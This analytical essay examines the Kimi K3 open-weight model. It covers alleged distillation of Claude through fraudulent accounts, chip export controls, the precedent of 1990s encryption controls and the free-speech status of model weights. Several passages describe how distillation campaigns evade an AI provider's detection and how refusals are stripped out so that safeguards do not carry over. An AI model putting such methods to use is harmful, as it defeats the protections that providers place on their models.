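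Alibaba shows how quickly a company's interest in publishing can change. According to Thompson, it stopped releasing the weights of its best models early in 2026, then promised in July to publish Qwen3.8 Max. He suspects that Xi Jinping's speech in favour of open AI influenced that promise. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

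Alibaba has a large cloud business, so Bedor's reasoning would make it a natural publisher of open models. Ball's post offers a simple explanation for why it might stop. He thinks Chinese companies publish partly because they are behind and few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model, so a company has less reason to publish once it catches up. Moonshot, however, published K3.1 Pro that same month. For open models to stay close to the frontier, at least one company with enough money has to find publishing worthwhile each time, though it need not always be the same company.

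## Copying from American models, restricted chips and the race with China

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had copied from Anthropic's Claude Fable and used Nvidia chips that American rules keep from Chinese companies. He offered this as an explanation for how a Chinese company had come so close to the American leaders. If K3 depended on answers from American models and on American chips, the US government could make the next Chinese model harder to build without restricting the use of K3.

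### What the White House alleged

Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to Reuters' Chiacu. According to Quartz, he claimed that Moonshot had "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation, which let it switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

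Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

Moonshot had already faced this charge in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused it, DeepSeek and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Kratsios issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based in China. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls.

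China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July, calling the accusations baseless. It pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, 2026). On the same day, Anthropic published a statement on open weights by Dario Amodei, who called for action against large-scale distillation in general.

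### How distillation works

A company that wants to learn from a closed model first collects tasks it wants its own model to do well, such as repairing faulty programs. It sends them to the closed model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, for example by running each repaired program to see whether it works. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the remaining answers, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

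A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A company that owns both models can use all of these numbers. For each token of text, it adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *q*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for that token, and *p*(*v*) is the student's. The total is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. An outsider usually sees only the token that the teacher chose, *y*, and can therefore only reduce −log *p*(*y*). If the teacher would write "quick" 60% of the time, "fast" 30% and "rapid" 10%, its owner can copy all three numbers at once. The outsider sees one word and needs many answers to learn the proportions, which is one reason to collect so many exchanges.

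The teacher can also act as a judge. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher picks the best one, and the student trains on that. Because the student learns from its own answers, it can improve without picking up much of the teacher's style.

Distillation passes on what appears in the teacher's answers, including ways of breaking a problem into steps, using tools and checking work, but not the teacher's weights or any knowledge that the questions did not draw out. The student must also be capable to begin with, because a weak model can imitate the form of an expert's reasoning without being able to carry it through.

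Distillation doesn't necessarily transfer the teacher's safeguards to the student. The student's developer can delete every refusal before training, and the teacher's filters stay on its owner's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

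Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones, but not level with them. Lambert points out that a student model can outperform the teacher model it learned from. Both can be right, since a student may overtake its teacher on some tasks after further training, but a lab that relies on copying still has to wait for someone else to build the next teacher.

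### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's September report on misuse contains the most detailed public evidence against Moonshot. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot "with high confidence". It attributes 151 million to Alibaba over the same period.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used Claude's reasoning to train its own models. Some of the relayed requests contained sensitive information, including working passwords from large Chinese companies, whose staff had no way of knowing that their messages were going to an American competitor.

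Anthropic's account of a rival is specific and supports the charge that Moonshot copied from Claude on a large scale, but outsiders can't check the records behind it. It gives much less support to the charge about Fable. Anthropic mentions one distillation case that involved Fable, but it says the campaigns it traced to particular Chinese labs were aimed at its Opus models. Most of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus.

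The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they contributed to K3. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, 23 million answers would total 46 billion tokens. That is tiny compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but very large for teaching a pretrained model to reason or use tools. Some of the exchanges may have been used only to answer customers.

### How much of K3 copying explains

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to use Fable. Accounts of when Fable became available differ because it came out twice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released it on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June when the government restricted foreigners' access, and restored it on 1 July. Willison (2026) quotes a notice written for Claude that gives the same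 dates. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable's first release, but the public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 of those days.

Zvi reports that K3's training data ends in early 2026, months before Fable existed, so Fable can't have contributed to most of K3's pretraining. It could have contributed to the later training. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges over 92 days average 250,000 a day, and at that rate it could have collected 4.5 million from Fable in 18 days. But Moonshot would also have had to train K3 on them and test the result in the same few weeks, so Fable is unlikely to account for much of K3's ability. Older Claude models had been available for far longer.

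K3 behaves like Claude in some ways. Zvi collected several examples in the first days. One tester found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Another noticed that its reasoning, like Claude's, tended to end with decisions about formatting. A third found that K3, like Claude, gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the question was about investing in Anthropic.

These signs have other possible explanations. Moonshot was K3's only host at the time, and if it was relaying any K3 requests to Claude, some testers may have been talking to Claude itself. Models can also pick up another model's name from web pages. Repeating the tests on the published weights would rule out relaying.

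K3's weakness in hacking is harder to interpret. Claude's safeguards may have kept the subject out of the copied answers. Fable's filters pass blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so anyone copying Fable would have collected poorer answers about hacking than about ordinary programming. But an X user whom Zvi quotes thought it more likely that open models were worse at reasoning, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that copying Claude's general reasoning should have improved K3's hacking anyway.

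Most people who had examined K3 closely thought copying explained only part of its success. Dean Ball wrote that its performance could not be "explained away by distillation", although he worked for OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot. Lambert gave more credit to Moonshot's skill, and to the fact that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. Zvi was sure Moonshot had copied from Claude, but called this "nothing close to the whole story".

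The researcher Gavin Leech estimated, in figures that Zvi reproduces, that 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from Claude. That includes 3 points for imitating its answers, 5 for having strong models grade Moonshot's own training data, and 7 for having them choose between K3's answers. Leech attributed a larger share, 25%, to tuning the model for tests. These are guesses, and they cover only the gains that seemed out of proportion, so they don't mean that 15% of K3's total ability came from Claude.

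A delay at another company, Z.ai, is stronger evidence that copying matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai missed its November target for a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American defences against distillation. If a lab falls behind schedule when it can no longer copy, copying must have been saving it time. Z.ai still released a smaller model that month, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the smaller model match others three to four times its size.

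Copying from Claude probably made K3's later training faster and cheaper, but the available evidence doesn't support the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable.

### Where legitimate distillation ends

None of the main parties to the dispute wants to outlaw distillation itself. The July industry letter defended it, and Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

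They object when it is done covertly, on a huge scale and against the owner's wishes. According to Axios, the administration distinguishes small or authorised distillation from industrial-scale distillation that uses fake accounts or breaches a company's terms. Chan (2026) says in the Brookings Institution explainer *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* that it is difficult to separate legitimate uses of a model from large distillation campaigns. For example, a single request to repair a program looks the same whether the customer wants to use the program or train a model on the answer.

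The Chinese ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under a licence that allows this, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. The charge of a double standard would be stronger if the American companies had also used false identities.

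"Theft" is still an awkward word for it, because Moonshot did not take Claude's weights and Anthropic was selling the answers to other people. The clearest wrongs Anthropic alleges are the fraudulent accounts and the broken terms of service, and they would be just as wrong if Moonshot had kept K3 closed. Alibaba, which Anthropic says copied far more, has kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. A rule against using open-weight models would not have stopped either company from copying.

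### The chips in Thailand

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. A Chinese company can avoid importing such chips by using them in another country. The Next Web reports that American officials had been examining whether companies used a loophole to send advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

Kratsios did not make clear whether Moonshot owned the restricted servers in Thailand or rented time on somebody else's, and he said only that it had "likely" used the chips for training. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed to The Information that it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips.

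Some indirect evidence supports the broader claim that Moonshot relies on computing power outside China. In November, people familiar with the company said it usually leaves about six months between major models and expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. They did not say which chips Moonshot used or where, so their account doesn't confirm the allegation about Thailand.

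Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought K3 underscored the limits of American chip controls, but the allegation affects what those limits are. Training K3 on Chinese chips would suggest that Chinese labs can do without Nvidia. If Moonshot instead used GB300s in Thailand, the controls failed because it got around them, and stricter enforcement might work.

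### Whether the race has a finish line

Officials who talk about chips and distillation usually say that America must win the AI race. Bedor sees AI as a general technology that free models help every country adopt, not a race with a finish line. On this view, an American hospital benefits from using K3, and it matters little that the model is Chinese.

Amodei gives the strongest answer. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than America has and use them to gain "permanent military superiority" or to repress its own people more thoroughly than was possible before. If a country gained such an advantage, others could not undo it by adopting the technology later.

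The disagreement depends partly on whether a small lead would grow. Suppose AI speeds up AI research, so that reaching the next level of ability takes twelve months, then six, then three, then one and a half. A country that starts six months late reaches each level six months late. At month 18 it is one level behind. At month 22.5 it is three levels behind, though still six months late. If every level took the same time, the gap in levels would stay about the same, and Bedor's picture of gradual absorption would fit better.

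Real progress is unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, because research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time. But the example shows why being fewer months behind doesn't always mean a smaller gap in capability. Zvi makes this point about K3, saying it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but "the months are denser now".

A country also has to turn a technical lead into weapons, and armed forces, like businesses, absorb new technology slowly, which supports Bedor's argument. But he assumes that the countries adopting the technology are mainly trying to become richer. When they are preparing for a possible war, what matters is their relative strength, and a free model that helps both equally gives neither an advantage.

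### Why Amodei's argument favours chip controls

Amodei says his main fear does not depend on whether Chinese companies publish their weights, and still less on whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trains in secret for the army and the security ministry, and forbidding an American bank to run K3 would not affect it.

A case in Anthropic's September report suggests that openness may matter little. A user whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese army asked what appeared to be Kimi to study records of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and judge whether that person was behaving abnormally. Moonshot's service, which the user was working through, sent the request to Claude, a closed American model. This was the kind of request Amodei fears, and it involved no published weights.

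Restricting chips would affect secret and published models alike, because both need computing power. Amodei argues that China can't make enough advanced chips, so without American ones it can't build stronger models than America does. He also wants to stop large-scale distillation, because copying lets a lab get more out of the chips it has.

Moonshot's expected delay illustrates the effect. A lab's newest model is three months old on average if the lab releases a major model every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. The longer gap would therefore put the lab about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as K3 was. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if other Chinese labs released models in between.

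Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that shutting China out only encourages it to build its own technology, and The Next Web notes that Z.ai already has a data centre that runs entirely on Chinese chips. Chip controls could slow China now but make it more independent later. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how soon the most important advances come and how quickly Chinese chip makers improve. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the answer, since Nvidia would like to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

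Amodei's argument is a reason to be careful about publishing the weights of the very best American models, and to protect those weights from theft. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so if an American company published the weights of a model better than any in China, the Chinese army could use it even if it lacked the chips to train it. The argument doesn't justify keeping Americans from using models that China already has.

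### Why wide adoption could itself be a loss

Others worry about the race even if China never takes the technical lead. Chan argues that the contest is also about who uses the models and how, and that publishing weights has let Chinese companies compensate for lower quality with wider use.

One version of the argument is about technical standards. Ball argued in 2024 that America should lead in open-source AI because open protocols and open software "tend to define global standards". If programmers around the world learn to build on Kimi, their tools and habits will suit the next Kimi model. Lambert thinks it is important for American companies to keep making the best models so that the United States can shape the technology and the values in it.

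Adoption can also give China political influence, because companies that depend on Chinese models have a reason to oppose measures against the models' developers, whatever they think of the Chinese government. Nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut them off from Chinese open models, and China's Commerce Ministry cited their appeal when it argued against sanctions.

Still, this dependence is weaker than relying on Chinese telephone networks, because China can't switch off a copy of K3 running in the United States. A company that moved from Claude to Kimi for a lower price can move again, though this will be harder if it has spent months adapting Kimi to its own data.

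The fear of losing users is therefore mainly an argument for better American open models. Banning Chinese models in the United States would not change the options for buyers in Brazil or Indonesia, but a strong, cheap American model would give them a reason to choose it instead.

### How firmly China is committed to openness

Xi Jinping's July speech endorsing open-source AI presented Beijing as the technology's global benefactor, according to Semafor. Because the speech coincided with the release of such a strong model, Lambert inferred that the Chinese government saw no serious danger in publishing current models. He thinks the government watches the risks closely and would step in if it measured a serious danger.

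Ball had a less flattering explanation. He guessed that about three quarters of China's tolerance of such releases came from "strategic blindness" about how powerful AI would become, and the rest from its usual push for exports and its lack of chips for serving customers. A lab that can't run its model for everyone who wants it loses less by letting others host it. If he is right about the chips, American export controls have helped cause the many open-weight releases that now worry American officials.

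Even before Xi said anything, the companies had reasons to publish their models. Lambert thinks they did so mainly to win users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley, and would otherwise have behaved much like OpenAI or Anthropic. Zvi reads the government's approach as a deliberate strategy of following closely behind American labs and using openness to spread the results.

Xi also spoke of the need for control. Zvi expects Beijing to keep its models open as long as that suits it, then "come down hard" if it has to. China's October proposal for export controls on AI hacking tools fits this expectation, as do reports that it might limit foreigners' access to its models.

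## Whether encryption controls are a good precedent

Bedor's claim that nobody can suppress open models rests mainly on the history of encryption software. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Bedor writes that the attempt failed and put Americans at a disadvantage. He adds that courts eventually ruled that publishing encryption source code is protected speech, and that the government relaxed its rules. Most of this is right, but he overstates how much the courts settled and how completely the controls failed.

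Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, mainly governments and armies used it. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, quotes a State Department official who feared that its spread would deny the United States foreign intelligence and help terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence.

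### PGP and Netscape's two browsers

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer owners very strong encryption for their email. Copies appeared on the internet and soon left the country. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan and turn back into a working program. According to Fletcher, the export rules issued later that year exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk.

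Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had a harder time because it was a company with products to sell. It created SSL, which protected credit card numbers sent to websites, and had to make two versions. The American version used 128-bit secret keys. The international version also used 128-bit keys but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving 40 secret. Bedor points out that the international version was much easier to get, so many Americans used it too.

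An attacker without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, about 310 million billion billion times as many.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a Netscape session protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The machines tried an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right one after searching a little over half of the possibilities. Later that month a group of volunteers broke another session in about 32 hours. Finding a 128-bit key at Doligez's pace would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ years, and a computer a billion times faster would still have needed hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

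### What the courts settled

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules controlled encryption software but not "hash functions", which turn an input into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. Bernstein sued after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his paper about it, and even a set of instructions in English.

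Bernstein won in the trial court, and in May 1999 an appeal panel upheld the decision by two votes to one. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a "prior restraint" on speech, which American courts rarely allow. She objected especially that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security or foreign policy, that a decision had no deadline once it reached the President, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

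Bedor omits that on 30 September, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place. A later appeal court says the judges cancelled it because the dispute no longer needed deciding, while the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says the government settled. Either way, Bernstein's best-known victory has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

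Meanwhile the government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department, which still required licences. In January 2000 Commerce let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single technical review, and let programmers post free source code online if they notified the government.

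The other important case involved Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. He added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

The only appeal ruling that still stands from these two cases therefore came three months after the government had largely relaxed the controls, and it did not decide whether they were lawful. The lawsuits probably helped change the policy, but so did American software companies, which were losing foreign customers.

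### The flaws found in 2015

The weak encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. Web servers had to communicate with both kinds of browser, so their software supported "export-grade" keys as well as strong ones, and many operators never turned the old option off. The rules had also limited the length of the separate keys that a browser and a server use to agree on a secret, usually to 512 bits. These keys depend on different mathematics, so they need to be much longer than the keys Doligez attacked to be as secure.

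In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack. An attacker between a browser and a server, for example on a public wireless network, could change the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export version. The server then replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same key until they restarted, so one broken key exposed many connections. More than a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the public site of the National Security Agency, which had advised on the export controls.

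Two months later, another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers shared the same large prime number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

These flaws are good evidence against making companies build weaknesses into their products, but weaker evidence against restricting open-weight models. If a government stopped a company from publishing a model, nobody would have to put a flawed version of it into hospitals and banks.

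### What carries over to model weights

A published file is as hard to recall now as it was in 1991, when PGP was released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. K3 is far larger than PGP, which slows copying a little, but a company with a fast connection can still download it in hours. Exporting K3 as a printed book, as was done with PGP, would be impractical because it would fill more than 900 million pages, even if each of its four-bit numbers were printed as a single character.

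The encryption rules also mainly restricted people who obeyed the law. Netscape shipped a product with weak encryption because the company was easy to find and had a business to lose, and Junger kept his programs off his website. Criminals could use PGP regardless of the rules. A ban on K3 would similarly restrict American banks, which would comply, but it would not stop ransomware gangs from using the model.

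Foreign suppliers also limited what the encryption rules could achieve. PGP used a cipher from Switzerland, and two programmers in Australia published a free version of SSL that American export law could not restrict. The problem is greater with K3, because the supplier that critics worry about is foreign.

The encryption rules restricted exports of American software, while Bedor is arguing against proposals to keep Chinese models out of the United States. The United States never banned Americans from importing or using strong encryption, so the 1990s don't show how such a ban would work. But PGP combined American and Swiss work, just as a Kimi model fine-tuned in the United States combines Chinese and American work, which supports Bedor's point that a "Chinese" model would be hard to define.

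According to Lichtenberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia instead compares open-weight models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. That comparison is useful for thinking about the benefits of sharing, but it helps little in judging whether suppression works, because governments never seriously tried to suppress ordinary open-source software.

### What makes a frontier model different

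One person can write a cipher. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, and Fletcher notes that Snuffle's source code fits on fewer than four printed pages. If a government had stopped Zimmermann and the developer of Snuffle, thousands of other people could have done the same work from published mathematics. But only a few organisations can train a model like K3, because it takes thousands of advanced chips, a great deal of money and a large staff.

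K3 also needs a data-centre server, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. Governments can therefore limit K3's use somewhat by regulating hosting companies, an option they never had with PGP. This option will become less useful if smaller models can eventually do what K3 does now.

The most important difference is that encryption mainly protects people, while a strong AI model can find software flaws for people who want to fix them or exploit them. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into a hospital's network. When the controls on encryption failed, the government lost some ability to listen in, but everyone who shopped or banked online became safer. Bedor's history shows that a government can fail to stop a technology and later be glad it failed, but it can't show that a similar failure with AI would turn out as well.

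Officials in the 1990s also believed they faced a serious danger, and most people now think they exaggerated it. That is a reason to ask for evidence before restricting a model. The evidence on hacking is already stronger than any the government could offer against PGP, because testers have watched models carry out attacks, but there is still little evidence on biology.

### Recalling a model and preventing the next one

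Bedor writes that open-source AI is "too difficult to control". This is almost certainly true of K3, whose files have been public since July. Any rule made now could only limit who hosts them or uses them openly.

The next model is easier to affect than one already released, because it still has to be built and paid for. An American developer would probably obey an order to keep its weights private, since the US government could enforce it. The government can't give Moonshot such an order, but it can make the next Kimi slower and more expensive to build by restricting chips. Just Security published an analysis arguing that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays and may gain time, but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

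The encryption controls also delayed the spread of strong encryption, so it is too simple to say they failed. They worked badly against people who were determined to have secrecy, who could get PGP from the start. But they worked quite well against everyone else, because most foreigners who bought an American browser used whatever encryption came with it, and that was weak until about 2000.

That was close to the worst possible result for encryption, because it left ordinary shoppers without the protection that criminals had. A delay could be more valuable with AI, if software makers used it to fix flaws or governments used it to prepare for new diseases. But the rule would have to delay the publication of a dangerous ability. One that delayed only law-abiding Americans would repeat the mistake of the 1990s.

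### Whether weights are speech

If weights count as speech, the First Amendment could block some restrictions in the United States even if they worked well. No court seems to have decided whether weights are speech. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a post in which Dean Ball wrote that the most important legal questions in AI "all relate to the First Amendment".

Supporters of free-speech protection start from Bernstein and Junger. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), by Noble and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), applies the principle that "code is speech" to export controls on AI. EFF is the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein. Noble and McSherry were objecting to the government's limits on foreigners' access to Anthropic's closed models, but their reasoning would also cover open ones. EFF accepts that serious cybersecurity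 risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and even-handed.

An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law. The government would have to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means of meeting it.

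Rozenshtein thinks weights, unlike source code, are not speech. Programmers write source code partly for each other, and a trained reader can follow it. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and learn what their author meant, and the numbers mainly serve to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

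Researchers learn from weights, for example by comparing the internal activity of different models, so they could argue that sharing weights is part of scientific discussion. Rozenshtein answers a similar argument by saying that people mainly use weights for other purposes. Bernstein's case doesn't settle the matter, because weights look more like object code, the strings of ones and zeros that machines run, than like Snuffle, and Fletcher expressly gave no opinion on object code.

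The closest recent ruling concerns Defense Distributed, which publishes files for making pistols on a 3D printer. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who aren't licensed gun makers. In February 2026, Judge Krause held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Courts must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it expresses. The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed.

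Under this test, Moonshot's technical description of K3 would clearly be speech, but the weights might not be. The ruling binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and rejects Junger's broader view. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve the disagreement.

K3's developer, a Chinese company operating in China, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, in a case that involved a copy of the *Peking Review*. If weights are speech, an American who wants K3 could rely on that decision, especially against a ban that the government justified by the model's political slant.

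Rozenshtein also accepts that people may have a right to use a model even if its weights aren't speech, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He thinks this right rarely protects the weights, since most people use models through the cloud. But most K3 users depend on others to host it, so a ban on hosting would directly restrict their use of it.

Even if courts protect weights as speech, the government could win. In 2001 another appeal court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Under the test Martin set out in Junger's case, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The government would struggle to show the second for a ban on downloading K3, since the people it most needs to stop can get the file elsewhere.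 A rule against releasing a new American model with a proven dangerous ability would have a much better chance of surviving.

Legal writers disagree about how much room this leaves. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little room for federal regulation of open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Fletcher's withdrawn opinion is still a useful guide to those protections. Officials would need clear grounds for refusing a licence and a short deadline for deciding, and developers would need a quick appeal to a judge.

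## What the United States could restrict and what it has done

The United States had not banned private use of Kimi K3 by early December 2026. Officials had threatened Moonshot with sanctions, investigated Chinese companies' access to American chips, and tightened the rules on renting those chips abroad, but Americans could still download the weights. Most of the government's existing powers deal with exports, payments or its own purchases, so each covers only part of what people do with a published file.

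### Putting Moonshot on the Entity List

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to Axios. Anyone supplying specified American goods, software or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List needs a licence from the Commerce Department.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list, and it doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. In November it added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that any diversion took place. Commerce will refuse licences to supply these firms by default.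 It can also list many organisations at once, as it did with 80 in March 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

Listing Moonshot would restrict anyone, American or foreign, who supplies it with items covered by US export law, making chips, servers and some software harder for it to get. It wouldn't stop an American from downloading K3, because the file would be coming from Moonshot rather than going to it. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios story, overstates what the list itself requires when it describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a lab's technology without a licence.

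Companies have continued to use Z.ai's models even though it has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in eighteen months after the listing, and Coinbase steered employees towards GLM models. Listing Moonshot might do more to discourage big cloud companies from offering K3, because they need a contract with Moonshot and their lawyers would have to check what technology they sent to Moonshot.

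Diplomacy has been a bigger obstacle to restrictions than the law. A month before K3 came out, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Supply-chain rules

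The Commerce Department could also use a 2019 executive order to impose something closer to a ban. The order lets it forbid transactions in information technology from "foreign adversaries", including China, if it finds an unacceptable security risk. In 2024 Commerce used this power to stop the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling software or supplying updates in the United States. A similar rule for K3 could bar American companies from hosting the model or building it into products they sell.

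Kaspersky's customers could legally keep the software they had, but antivirus software is of little use without updates. K3 doesn't need updates, so a rule modelled on the Kaspersky one would leave existing private copies working as well as before. It also wouldn't apply to hosts in other countries.

The emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order has an exception for "informational materials". Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and Moonshot's American users could argue that weights are informational materials too. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law largely because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reason wouldn't apply to a copy of K3 running on an American server.

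### Financial sanctions

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act already lets the government sanction foreigners who steal American trade secrets. On 19 October, the government used it to sanction five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing secrets about AI. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), they were a company Ding had founded, an investment firm, two of its funds and a subsidiary. The case did not involve Moonshot or distillation, but it shows how the government can use such sanctions.

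OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, freezes the investment funds' property and forbids all transactions with them except the import of goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt.

Similar sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying for its service or investing much in its planned share sale in Hong Kong. They would also stop Microsoft, Amazon and Google from signing the revenue-sharing agreements that K3's licence requires of large hosts. Those companies could then not legally offer K3, even though its weights would still be public.

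A bank that runs K3 for its own staff doesn't pay Moonshot anything. It might be able to continue, but unlike a criminal, it would first need its lawyers to decide whether relying on Moonshot's licence counts as a forbidden transaction.

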